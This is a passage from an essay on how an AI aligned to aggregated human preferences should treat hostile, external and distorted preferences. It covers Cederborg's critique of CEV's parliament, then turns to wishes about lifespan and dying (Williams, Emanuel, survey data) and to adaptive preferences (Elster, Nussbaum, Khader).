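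The lesser punishment can still be terrible, because it only has to be milder than the worst punishment a very capable AI could devise. Suppose that 1% of people are fanatics, and that each heretic values a good future at 1, the lesser punishment at −5,000 and the maximum punishment at −1,000,000. Without a deal, a heretic has a 99% chance of the good future and a 1% chance of the maximum punishment, which gives an expected value of about −9,999. The lesser punishment is better for her at −5,000, so her delegate votes for it.

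### What one per cent can demand

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and gave a simpler version of it. Suppose that 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If there is no deal, each of the other 99% can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The hostile 1% could offer to take everything and leave the others with an outcome worth 0, which is neither good nor bad for them. The others would accept, because having no deal is worth −0.01 to them.

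More generally, if a share p of people is hostile and Hell is worth −H, having no deal is worth (1 − p) − pH to the others, so they would give up as much as p(1 + H) of a good future to get a deal.

| Hostile share | Value of Hell | Value of no deal | Most the others would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 0.1% | −100 | 0.899 | 10.1% |
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 | Everything |
| One in a million | −1,000,000 | −0.000001 | Everything |

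If 1% of people wanted all the resources but had no wish to hurt anyone, they could demand at most 1% of the resources. If Hell is valued at −100, hostility multiplies a group's maximum demand by 101.

The problem also arises when the stakes are lower. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested an example with some cake and five people, one of whom is a sadist who likes spanking. If cake is worth 1 to each of the others and a spanking −10, having no deal is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to each of them, so they would do better to give him all the cake.

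These calculations give the most that the others would concede, which may be more than they need to concede. The hostile 1% also want a deal, because without one they have a 99% chance of getting nothing. Suppose they value either Hell or all the resources at 1, and getting nothing at 0. If the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, the 1% get 51% of the future. If they divide the gain in proportion to their numbers, the 1% get only 2%, which is still twice their share of the population. So with Yudkowsky's numbers, the 1% benefit from being hostile, but how much they benefit depends on the bargaining rule. Cederborg's fanatics are worse in one respect, since they want punishment and might not accept resources instead.

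A rule against blackmail would not solve this problem, because the hostile people in Yudkowsky's note are not making threats to improve their position. They would create Hell if they were in charge, and their delegates only have to represent that preference honestly.

Bostrom's original parliament has the same weakness, but it rarely matters there. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg and Chi (2024) point out that a person is unlikely to believe in a moral theory that demands suffering for the other theories she finds plausible. But among billions of people, some will certainly want others to suffer. The flaw went unnoticed for years after Arbital adopted the idea in 2016. In his note, Yudkowsky agrees that the flaw is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who might miss such a flaw, perhaps including himself, is not smart enough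 to implement CEV reliably.

### Whether another voting rule would do better

A plain weighted sum easily rejects Hell in Yudkowsky's example. If one person in 100 is hostile, Hell gives him 1 and each of the others −100, for a total of −9,899. The good future gives him 0 and each of the others 1, for a total of 99. Hell would win only if he valued it at more than 9,999. The sum counts his victims' suffering against his wish, whereas in the parliament that suffering gives him bargaining power. But a sum protects people less well against a crowd than against a few fanatics, since it also let 5,000 people who mildly disliked Leo outweigh his life.

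The sum also needs a common scale for everyone's utilities, and a bad choice of scale can let one person determine the outcome. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (January 2025) examines a sum that first rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance. In his example, Bob wants exactly one outcome and finds all others equally worthless.

Suppose there are N options, and Bob gives 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest. His scores have a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so dividing by it turns his 1 into about √N. An ordinary person who gives 1 to half the options and 0 to the other half has a standard deviation of ½, so her 1 becomes only 2. Bob therefore outvotes n ordinary people if √N is more than 2n, even if they all give his favourite 0, the lowest score. He needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options to outvote eight billion people, and an AI that could rearrange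 the world would have far more than that.

Cederborg points out that keeping the parliament but dropping the lottery would let a 51% majority hurt the other 49%, if the majority agreed about everything and thought hurting them would be "sort of nice". In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared about persecuting people would not risk a civil war over it, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk.

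The designer could instead keep the lottery and allow only options that make nobody worse off. This would prevent the fanatics from voting for Hell, but it would also leave no options to vote for. Cederborg argues that among billions of people, every option makes someone worse off, including doing nothing. For example, a single fanatic who cannot bear to see heretics prosper could block every improvement in the heretics' lives.

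### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own remedy changes which preferences the AI considers. In his 2023 post, he proposes that the AI should count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule applies to everyone. It resembles Rovner's answer of "over themselves", but it gives Steve a say over the AI's goals for him, not a veto over everything that affects him.

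The fanatics' wish fails both conditions, so it doesn't count. Without it, the hostile 1% in Yudkowsky's example could at most hope to take all the resources, so having no deal would be worth 0.99 to the others instead of −0.01. Friendly wishes about other people still count, which is an advantage over Dworkin's proposal to count only personal preferences.

Punishment is a harder case. The bereaved father wants his son's murderer executed because he thinks the murderer deserves it. The AI ignores this preference because it isn't concern for the murderer's well-being, and the murderer probably wouldn't approve of counting it. The AI would also ignore a wish for a prison sentence if the only reason was that the murderer deserved it. It could still have him locked up to protect other people, because their wish to be safe is about themselves. The rule therefore settles the dispute about retribution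 in advance, as does any filter that removes retributive preferences.

The rule also depends on when a preference is "about" someone. The fanatics may never have heard of Steve. They want heretics punished, and he is one, so to protect him the rule has to treat a general preference as being about everyone it covers. But this could give too much protection to someone who refuses all limits on himself. Yudkowsky mentions an imaginary Dennis who thinks it is only fair that he should own the world. Dennis would not approve of any preference that conflicted with his owning it. If every such preference counts as being about Dennis, the AI must ignore a farmer's wish to keep her own field.

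A narrower reading would cover only preferences that people would still direct at Dennis if they had everything else they wanted. The farmer has no interest in Dennis once her field is safe, so this reading does not cover her wish, and it still counts. The fanatics' wish is excluded because they would want Steve punished even if he never affected them. Cederborg leaves the terms open and says that almost any common-sense reading would stop the fanatics. That is probably right, but stopping Dennis requires a more exact definition.

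Parents and children show why the rule allows for concern as well as approval. A small boy may object to a vaccination, but his parents' wish that he have it counts because it is for his good. Babies are a harder case for a scheme in which the AI follows only each individual's own extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an ordinary adult, so extrapolating it alone might produce something very strange. Under Cederborg's rule, the parents' hope that their baby will grow up normally would count.

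The same allowance also admits the preferences of Margaret's children, who want her to have the operation she has refused. If the AI counts only the 0.04 of each child's preference that is for her sake, her four children have a total of 0.16 against her 0.2, and she can go home. If she had six such children, they would have 0.24, and she would have surgery. The rule protects her from people who wish her harm, but she would still need a personal sphere to stop people who love her from overriding her refusal.

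An inquisitor might also say he is concerned for the heretic, because he sincerely believes that pain will save her soul. The AI would count his wish if it went by his idea of her well-being, but not if it went by hers. If it goes by hers, however, it may also have to ignore the parents who want their son to have an injection when he sees no good in it. The AI could ask what the boy would want if he were older and knew more, but that brings back the disputes about idealised preferences.

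The rule fails to protect some victims because nobody has a preference about them in particular. The neighbours who want a road through Leo's house may not care about Leo. The artificial people whom Arbital's cruel majority would enslave are not among the humans whose approval the AI seeks.

Cederborg generalizes from his examples, arguing that any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV, denies Steve a meaningful say over which preferences about him it adopts. He concludes that Steve should oppose all such proposals. This seems too strong if it means that the AI would probably treat Steve badly, since other people's wishes about him may be kind even if he has no control over them. It is more convincing as a claim about risk, because a very capable AI could find a way to hurt him through whatever he cares about. Steve therefore has reason to want more protection than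 the hope that most people are kind.

Yudkowsky's argument against a bill of rights also applies to this remedy, since the programmers would be writing one of their own moral principles into the initial dynamic. If they made the principle revisable, a cruel majority could revise it. Leaving it out would not be neutral either, because the programmers would then be choosing an unfiltered sum.

### Whether anyone would remain a fanatic

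Some readers reply that the problem will not arise because people who call for eternal torture are confused and would stop if they thought it through. The first Fred supports this reply and the second does not, and nobody knows how many people are like each of them. Even a few fanatics could still endanger the parliament. With Hell at −100, about one person in 101 is enough to make having no deal worse than nothing for everyone else. If Hell can be eight billion times as bad as a good future is good, about one fanatic in a population of eight billion is enough. Rarity therefore protects the parliament only if there is a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be.

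Another reply does propose such a limit. Evolution seems to have made people capable of much more intense suffering than happiness, but designed minds might be capable of both equally. If Hell were only as bad as the good future was good, 1% of the population could demand at most 2% of the good future. But the delegates in the parliament would represent people alive now, and those people's fear of Hell gives the fanatics their power.

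The designer could also exclude fanatics, who are unpopular enough that few people would defend them. But others may then fight over who should be excluded next. Hostility also comes in degrees, and Cederborg notes that someone who wants to inflict only minor harm still gets a bargaining advantage, though a smaller one. If the designer excludes everyone who wants Hell, the largest advantage passes to people who want their neighbours beaten and, if they are excluded too, to people who want their neighbours humiliated. Ignoring the hostile part of each person's preferences avoids having to decide how much hostility should disqualify someone, and it leaves even a fanatic with a vote on everything else.

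## Preferences against one's own survival or longer life

A rule that protects Leo from his neighbours doesn't help us decide what to do about Margaret or Henry, because neither wishes anyone else harm and the survival in question is their own. People also hold milder views about how long to live, such as thinking eighty-five years would be plenty, and all these preferences are easy to confuse.

### Four preferences that sound alike

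Henry wants to die now. Margaret refuses a treatment that would lengthen her life. Ruth, who is 70 and healthy, hopes to live to about 85, as her parents did, and would turn down any extra decades. Walter thinks nobody should live much past 100, and he would ban any treatment that made it possible.

All four might agree that a person needn't live as long as possible, but they would respond differently to a pill that could repair a failing heart without surgery. Margaret would take it, because she objects to the operation and the weeks in intensive care, and an earlier death is only a side effect of avoiding them. Henry would refuse it, given how he feels now. Ruth would take it at 70 and refuse it at 95. Walter might take it himself but would object to a doctor giving it to a woman of 110.

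Only Walter's preference is external. It is easy to confuse with Ruth's because both of them might say "eighty-five years is enough", which can mean either that the speaker wants no more years or that nobody should have more. We can tell the two preferences apart by asking how each of them would react to a neighbour who planned to take a treatment that would let him live to 130. Ruth would wish him luck, while Walter would want somebody to stop him.

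Walter may not be hostile. He may want the ban only because he worries about crowded cities and unpaid pensions, in which case he would drop it if someone solved those problems. He may also believe that very long lives are bad for the people who live them. But whatever his motive, the ban would take thirty years from the neighbour. An AI that recorded only whether each person was for or against longer life would count Ruth's modest hope, and perhaps Margaret's refusal, as support for Walter's position.

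### Reasons for wanting no more life

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument against living forever in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). *Is human immortality possible?* (2020) explains that Williams thought death is bad for the person who dies, other things being equal, but also that immortality would be intolerable.

Both claims rely on what he called categorical desires. Many desires are conditional on being alive. If you are alive tomorrow, you would like to be free of toothache, but you don't want to stay alive in order to be free of it. A categorical desire has no such condition. Someone who wants to finish a book or see her daughter grow up has a reason to be alive to do it. Death is bad for her because it would prevent her from doing these things, and if she lost all her categorical desires, she would no longer have this kind of reason to go on.

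Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which Elina Makropulos is 342 years old because of an elixir and has become bored, cold and indifferent. Williams thought this would happen to anyone, whatever their temperament. He argued that if Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone with that character will eventually have happened to her. If her character changes enough for new things to matter, the person she becomes will have aims that mean nothing to her now, so her present desires give her no reason to want that distant future.

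John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that only some pleasures run out. A man who climbs a mountain to prove he can may have no reason to climb it again. But people can go on enjoying food, music, sex and prayer for as long as they live, if they space them out. Fischer also thought we should not ask more of an endless life than of an ordinary one. A girl of 15 would probably find the interests of her 75-year-old self dull, yet nobody concludes that she has no reason to want to reach 75.

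A defender of Williams could answer that the wish for a good dinner is conditional on being alive, since few people stay alive for the sake of dinner. Fischer's reply is more convincing for friendship and for work that leads to more work, which can be reasons to stay alive. Whether those reasons last forever may depend on the person. Some people are bored by 40 and others are still curious at 95, so a single rule about when life stops being worth living is unlikely to suit everyone.

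Williams's argument gives Ruth and Walter little support. It is about endless life, and thirty-five more years would hardly exhaust what Ruth could care about. His claim that death is bad for people who still have categorical desires counts against Walter's ban. Elina could also stop taking the elixir, so the risk of boredom is a reason to make sure people can stop a treatment rather than to keep them from starting it.

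In his essay *Why I Hope to Die at 75* (2014), the American oncologist and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel gave reasons for not wanting to live past 75, which is within an ordinary lifespan. He argued that medicine has lengthened old age without removing its disabilities, and that most people become less creative and mentally slower well before they die. He added that a long decline affects how their children and grandchildren remember them. By 75 he expected to have done his main work and seen his children well into their own lives. He intended to stop accepting treatment meant to prolong his life, including screening tests and eventually antibiotics, but to keep accepting pain relief. He did not plan to end his life, and he opposed legalising euthanasia.

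Emanuel wanted roughly what Ruth wants and planned to get it by doing what Margaret does. Unlike Walter, he didn't propose 75 as a limit for anyone else, and he reserved the right to change his mind. His argument is compatible with life at 80 being worth living, because someone can care about the shape of her life as well as the number of good years in it. A weighted sum that only added up good years would leave out her concern for its shape.

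The philosopher Christine Overall had already answered much of this in *Aging, Death, and Human Longevity* (2003). She pointed out that some of the hardship of old age comes from poverty, isolation and the way societies treat old people, which is a reason to change those conditions. The idea of a completed life also fits people who have had the chance to complete something. A woman who has spent fifty years doing dull work and looking after relatives may reach 75 with most of what she wanted to do still ahead of her. This is a strong objection to any general limit, including Walter's, but it doesn't show that Emanuel was wrong about his own life.

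### What people tell surveys

Emanuel's reason depends on decline, whereas Williams's would apply even to someone in perfect health. People who agree with Emanuel should therefore change their minds more than people who agree with Williams when they are told to assume good health in a survey.

Pew Research Center surveyed 2,012 American adults by telephone in March and April 2013 (*Americans on Living 120 Years or More*, 2013). Interviewers asked whether they would want hypothetical new treatments that slowed ageing and let people live decades longer, to at least 120 (*Living to 120 and Beyond*, 2013). The question included no guarantee of good health. Of the respondents, 56% said no and 38% said yes, but 68% thought most other people would choose the treatments.

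Most respondents therefore expected other people to want a treatment that most respondents did not want themselves. This mistake could affect a vote. Someone might support Walter's ban only because he expects nearly everyone to take the treatment and overcrowd the cities, and he might drop his support if he saw the figures.

Pew also found that 51% thought the treatments would be bad for society and 41% thought they would be good. Since 56% declined the treatments, at least 5% of the sample, like Ruth, declined them without thinking them bad for society. We can't tell from the survey how many people agree with Walter, because someone can think a thing is bad for society without wanting to ban it.

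The answers also depended on the question. Medical News Today (2013) reported a median ideal lifespan of 90, and Sagon (2013), in *Who Wants to Live to 120?*, noted that only 9% wanted to live past 100. So at least 29% of respondents wanted treatments that would let people live to 120 but did not name an ideal lifespan above 100. Perhaps they wanted slower ageing more than extra years.

In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) tested whether the desire for a longer life depends on health. They asked 1,000 people online whether they would like to live to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. If respondents could keep a youthful mind or a youthful body but not both, 65.3% chose 85. If they could keep both, 79.7% chose 120 or longer, and more than half of those wanted to live indefinitely. Of the people who had chosen 85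 when they could keep only one, 70.1% chose a longer life when they could keep both.

Donner and colleagues conclude that people dislike the idea of longer life because they wrongly equate it with a longer period of frailty. Their replication suggests a weaker effect. In that survey of 1,500 people, 74.4% wanted to reach 120 or more if their health was guaranteed, but so did 57.4% when it wasn't. The answer options were also far apart, so anyone who hoped for 100 healthy years had to choose between 85 and 120.

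A recent survey in Singapore found much less interest in long life, even with health guaranteed. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, analysed answers from 2,003 adults recruited door to door in 2024. Respondents said how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. About 65% chose more than 60 and up to 90 years, and only about 8% chose more than 120.

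| Survey | What respondents were to imagine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States | Treatments that slow ageing and allow life to at least 120 | 38% would want them |
| Donner, main survey | A youthful mind or body, but not both | About 35% chose 120 or longer |
| Donner, main survey | A youthful mind and body | 80% chose 120 or longer |
| Donner, replication | No guarantee of health | 57% chose 120 or longer |
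| Donner, replication | Guaranteed health | 74% chose 120 or longer |
| Rosenthal, Singapore | Best physical and mental health forever | 8% chose more than 120 |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because people in Singapore who wanted exactly 120 years had to choose the band from 90 to 120. But even if everyone outside the two groups just described (about 27% of the sample) wanted exactly 120, the share wanting 120 or longer would be 35%, less than half of the 80% in Donner's main survey. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly cultural. The surveys also offered different options and recruited people differently, which may have contributed.

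Promising health therefore changes many people's minds in some places, but a large group in Singapore still wanted an ordinary lifespan. Williams's account might suggest that people with more left to do would want more time. The Singapore survey found this, but the link was weak. Respondents rated how much more they wanted to achieve in areas such as personal growth, community work and wealth. These ratings, together with age, sex, education and ethnicity, explained only 4% of the variation in desired lifespan.

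How long people wanted to live was also unrelated to whether they would take drugs such as metformin, a diabetes medicine that might slow ageing. About a third were willing to take them. The lack of a relationship is not surprising, because the survey described the drugs as improving health and did not mention longer life. Still, it suggests that an AI could be wrong if it inferred how long someone wants to live from the drugs she takes.

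### The reversal test

Some people may prefer the present lifespan simply because it is the present one. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect such status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study they describe, Californian electricity customers chose among combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58% preferred to keep their unreliable service, and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

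The test applies when someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall. We ask whether decreasing it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. A quantity can usually take many values, and few of them are better than the values just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few. If she has no explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

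Walter thinks that raising the healthy lifespan from 85 to 100 would be bad, and presumably he also thinks that lowering it to 70 would be bad. So he has to explain what is special about 85. Bostrom and Ord discuss a report in which the US President's Council on Bioethics came close to asking this. After listing worries about longer lives, the Council wondered whether people should undo some of the past century's gains. It said it would not favour this and denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but did not pursue the question. Life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years in that century, so someone making Walter's argument in 1900 would have defended a lifespan that Walter would now think much too short.

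Walter might reply that evolution has made our lifespan about right, though evolution favours whatever spreads genes, which need not make a life go well. He might also cite the cost of redesigning pensions and careers, or the risk of unforeseen harm. Bostrom and Ord propose a second test, the double reversal test, for replies like these.

Suppose pollution is about to cut healthy lives from 85 years to 70, and a safe drug that slows ageing would restore those 15 years. Most people would want to use the drug. Years later the pollution clears, and people who took the drug can expect to reach 100. Should they bring the pollution back, or take up heavy smoking, to return to 85? If Walter says no, he accepts 100-year lives, along with the cost of new pensions and the risk of surprises. He then needs a reason to object to the same drug in a world that was never polluted.

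This is a good argument against Walter's confidence that longer lives would do harm, but it mainly shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord grant that people can sometimes meet that burden, and they do not claim to settle objections that have nothing to do with consequences. The test is also less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of lifespans is more likely to include the best one. Williams could agree that living 100 years is better than living 85 and still think an endless life intolerable. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof.

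The test gives even less reason to doubt Ruth's preference for living to 85. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. They may have grown fond of what they were given, which is not a mistake. Bostrom and Ord set such likings aside because they are concerned with judgements about whether a change would be good, which can be wrong in a way that likings cannot. Ruth's preference may be a liking. She has planned her savings around that age, and she hopes to die at about the same time as her friends and before her children. If so, it is no coincidence that the present lifespan suits her best, because she has built her life around it.

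They add that the test can help with a person's own decisions, and it would be fair to put the question to Ruth. Emanuel could answer that the years before 75 are mostly good and many of those after it are not, but this reason would no longer apply if a treatment prevented the decline. Ruth's reason might still hold, unless her hopes have shrunk to fit the years she expected to get, which would make her preference adaptive.

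### How steady a wish to die is

Henry isn't judging what length of human life is best, so the reversal test doesn't apply to him. It matters more whether his wish to die will last until next week.

For *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999), the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Max Chochinov and his colleagues asked cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day, along with symptoms such as pain, breathlessness, anxiety and depression. The change from one rating to the next was typically small, but many patients' ratings rose or fell sharply at some point, sometimes within a day. The largest swings were bigger over longer periods. The will to live was linked to depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being, and the relative importance of these factors changed as death approached.

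The study covered only patients well enough to keep answering, and it measured will to live, which can be low without the patient asking to die. Measuring instability by each patient's largest swing also exaggerates it, since anyone who answers often enough will have an odd day. A patient whose rating is low every day for a month differs from one whose rating drops on a bad night, even if both give the same answer that night.

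An AI that measured Henry's preference only once could easily get it wrong. Suppose he prefers death by a margin of 0.3 on two days out of ten and prefers life by 0.2 on the other eight. On average he prefers life by 0.1, but a measurement on a random day has a one in five chance of showing that he prefers death. In Yudkowsky's terms, his wish has a lot of spread, which is a reason for the AI to keep his options open by waiting, since he could still choose death after the ten days but could not undo that choice later.

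Richard Seiden's 1978 follow-up study covers a much longer period. Seiden, an American suicide researcher, traced several hundred people who had been stopped from killing themselves in San Francisco over more than three decades. The great majority were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is strong evidence against the common belief that people who are stopped will keep trying until they succeed.

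But his records covered only whether and how people had died, not what they wanted. Some survivors may have been glad to be alive, and others may have been unhappy for years. The people who were stopped may also have been less determined than those who weren't, and records can miss people who moved away. We can also learn little from the study about patients with only weeks to live, whose reasons for wanting to die may not pass as a crisis does.

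Both studies support delaying and helping Henry rather than acting on what he says today. They don't show that every wish to die is temporary, and assisted-dying laws have to settle how long such a wish must last before others should act on it. A doctor can ask Margaret next week whether she still refuses the operation, but there is no reason to treat her refusal as a sign of a suicidal crisis.

### One hundred people and one treatment

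Suppose a safe treatment stops ageing, and a community of 100 people has to decide what to do with it. Forty want it for themselves. Fifty agree with Ruth and decline it for themselves, but don't object to others taking it. Ten agree with Walter and want nobody to have it.

The result of a majority vote depends on the question:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want the treatment for yourself? | 40 | 60 |
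| Should people who want the treatment be allowed to have it? | 90 | 10 |

If the community asks the first question and treats the answer as a decision for everybody, nobody gets the treatment. The ten who agree with Walter then win with the help of fifty people who disagree with them. Pew's figure of 56% comes from a question of the first kind, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a majority against letting other people live longer.

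If each person's lifespan belongs to their personal sphere, forty people take the treatment and sixty do not. Everyone who agrees with Ruth gets what they want. The ten don't have to take the treatment either, but they have no say over whether the forty do. They may still have complaints about their own lives, for example if people who never age keep all the good jobs. Such complaints could justify limits on how long anyone holds a post, but letting forty people die of old age would need a much stronger justification.

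A personal sphere works only if each person can accept or refuse the treatment separately. But Yudkowsky discusses ageing for the whole species. He thinks humanity's extrapolated volition should choose a small set of background rules, which people would experience much like laws of nature, instead of arranging the details of their lives. His example of a rule we live under now is that "you will age, become weaker and sicker, slowly lose neurons, and die", which he calls "the diametric opposite of what I would prefer".

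That is his own preference, and he does not propose to program it into the AI. He makes the remark in the list of optional arrangements to which he also moved the rule that a "no" should need less agreement than a "yes". Suppose people did bring the rule back, and the AI required 70% agreement for a "yes" and 25% for a "no". These thresholds are invented, since Yudkowsky gives none, and they ignore how strongly people feel.

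If ending ageing counts as a "yes", because it steers humanity into one particular future, the forty fall well short of the 70% threshold and everyone goes on ageing. If it counts as a "no", because it prevents people from dying of old age, the forty easily pass the 25% threshold, and the AI would end ageing for everybody, including the fifty who had declined it for themselves. The result depends only on how someone describes the change, since the preferences are the same in both cases.

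Yudkowsky's rule that a "no" needs less agreement the fewer futures it rules out does not settle which description is right. A future without ageing rules out the way everyone has lived until now, which is a broad restriction. But stopping one particular cause of death leaves people free to do almost everything else. The ten could likewise claim to be saying "no" to the treatment. At a threshold of 25% they would be too few to block it, but at 10% they and the forty could each block what the other wants.

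A better rule would be that people age unless they choose not to. The fifty could accept this, and it keeps the most options open, since someone who starts the treatment can later stop. If the fifty support the rule, it has 90% agreement and passes even as a "yes". If they just don't mind it, it may have only forty supporters and fail as a "yes", although only ten people object.

Extrapolation might also change the numbers. If the fifty had declined because they imagined decades of frailty, and they changed their minds as often as the people in Donner's main survey who had first chosen 85, about 35 of them would want the treatment. That would make 75 in favour, enough for a "yes". If they were more like the respondents in Singapore, most would still decline. In both surveys, however, the offer included lasting health, so learning more about a real treatment would have the same effect only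 if the treatment could provide it.

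## What makes a preference distorted

A preference is distorted if the way it formed, or the way its holder expresses it, gives us reason to doubt that it reflects what that person really wants. If Ruth would have hoped to live to 100 in a country where most people did, we can ask whether she really wants 85 years or has just got used to the idea. Henry's wish to die raises a more urgent doubt of the same kind.

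### Five histories behind the same words

Henry says he wants to die because he is a burden to his daughter. Any of five things could have led him to say it.

| Source | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | He thinks his daughter wants her evenings back, but she doesn't | His wish about dying, but not his deeper wish for her happiness |
| Adaptation to few options | Nobody can take him outdoors, and he has stopped caring about anything outside his room | His preference |
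| Social pressure | Relatives keep mentioning what his care costs | His preference if he comes to agree with them, otherwise only what he says |
| Passing emotion | He had a terrible night | His preference, for a few hours or days |
| Deliberate manipulation | A nephew who expects to inherit tells him that his daughter cries about having to look after him | His preference if he believes the lie (a threat might change only what he says) |

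A false belief is the simplest source of distortion to deal with, because Henry still has the underlying wish and the belief only misdirects it. Adaptation can happen without any mistake. If Henry has lost interest in the garden because nobody can take him outdoors, he has no false belief to correct, but a wheelchair and a volunteer might revive his interest.

A passing emotion changes what Henry wants for as long as it lasts, so the main error is to treat what he wants then as settled. In despair, he may also say he wants things that he doesn't want even at the time. Manipulation usually works through one of the other sources of distortion. The nephew uses a false belief, but he could have used fear or shame. An honest mistake ends when somebody corrects it, but if the nephew's lie fails, he may try a better one.

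### Private and public preferences

Social pressure can change what a person wants, or only what he says he wants. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for stating a preference one doesn't hold because of what others would think or do. If Henry wants to live but says otherwise so as not to seem selfish, acting on his words would kill him against his will. A patient can also do the reverse and accept an operation she doesn't want because her family would otherwise accuse her of giving up.

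Kuran used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Each person speaks out once enough others have done so, and people differ in how many others they need.

Suppose that ten residents of a care home all privately dislike a rule against sending anyone over 80 to hospital. One will object whatever the others do. Two will each object once two others have. Six more will object once three, four, five, six, seven and eight others have, respectively, and the last will never object. Only one resident objects, because nobody is willing to be second. But if one of the two who need two others needed only one, she would object second, the other would object third, and the next six would follow in turn, making nine objections. All ten dislike the rule in both cases, so an AI that counted objections would learn very little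 about what they want.

Kuran also argued that falsification can change private preferences. If nobody publicly defends hospital care for old people, those who grow up later may never hear the case for it. They will then sincerely support the rule, and even an AI that could read minds would find no hidden preference.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the story against utilitarianism in his essay *Sour grapes* (1982). He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice when a process that pre-empts the choice may have shaped those wants.

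The weighted sum can justify the treatment that distorted a preference. Suppose Henry once gave a trip to the garden a utility of 0.6 and staying in his room a utility of 0. Cancelling a trip would then have lowered his utility by 0.6. After a year indoors he gives the trip 0 as well, so cancelling it no longer lowers his utility. Keeping him in his room is now acceptable under the weighted sum, although being kept there ended his wish to go out.

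LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, wanting something you can't have is painful, and people unconsciously relieve the pain by giving up the want. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which someone knows her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. For example, a violinist who loses a finger might set out to become a devoted teacher. Elster thought character planning was good for a person's autonomy, or at least not bad in the way sour grapes are.

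But both the fox and the violinist end up wanting what they can get, and Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never managed to say exactly how they differ. Elster noted that the fox typically belittles what he can't have, while the violinist comes to think better of what she can have. People with sour grapes also tend to give up more than their circumstances require. These are only tendencies, though, and Colburn finds three possible definitions in Elster's text.

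One explanation is that sour grapes result from a purely causal process, but the violinist's decision has causes too. Another is that sour grapes happen unconsciously, but so do hunger and tiredness, and nobody thinks that makes a wish for dinner suspect. The third is that drives shape the fox's preference, while the violinist's comes from a preference about which preferences to have. Colburn objects with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have disobedient wishes. If the second wish suppresses the first, a higher-order preference has shaped what she wants, yet she seems less free as a result.

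In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) proposes that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes do not. The fox presumably still likes grapes in general, and his only reason to think worse of these ones is that he can't reach them. The violinist's preferences are coherent because she has revised her reasons along with her ranking.

Colburn's own answer is that sour grapes involve covert influence, meaning that the holder of the preference is necessarily unaware of what explains it. The fox could hardly keep calling the grapes sour if he saw that he did so only because they hang too high. But the violinist can know exactly why she took up teaching and still want it just as much. Ruth seems closer to the violinist, since she can say that she planned for a life of 85 years because that was what she expected, and still be content with the plan.

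### Adaptation and flourishing

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave them up, but many people who have very little never wanted more, because nothing in their lives suggested that they could have it. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. Men doing lighter work earned more and could expect promotion. Jayamma seemed to accept this as the way things were, and she had no earlier wish for more that anyone could restore.

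Nussbaum also thinks adapting is often harmless, as when a child outgrows the dream of flying like a bird or becoming a great opera singer. She therefore looks at what a person has adapted to. A preference is suspect if the person has come to accept lacking something on her list of central human capabilities, which includes being able to live to the end of a life of normal length. By this standard it would be troubling if the women of a poor village were resigned to dying at 50, but not if Ruth has no wish to reach 130. People should have the opportunities on the list but don't have to use them, so Margaret can refuse her operation as long as she could really have had it.

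Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines an inappropriately adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that we believe the person might give up after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. Khader rejects the idea that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman's preference for eating less than her sons is bad for her health, but it is a sensible response to bad options if she has correctly calculated that she will need their support when she is old.

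Khader's definition fits Henry well if nobody has offered him any help at home and his wish to die would fade once help arrived. In that case, the obvious response is to provide the help. The definition fits Margaret badly, because she has good care and better conditions would not change her mind.

Both philosophers rely on a view about what is good for people, so they face the same objection as content filters, that the designer's own morality decides what counts. Khader tries to reduce this problem by considering only basic flourishing, on which people from different cultures might agree after discussion. They would probably agree that it includes good health and enough food, but they are much less likely to agree on how many years of life anyone needs.

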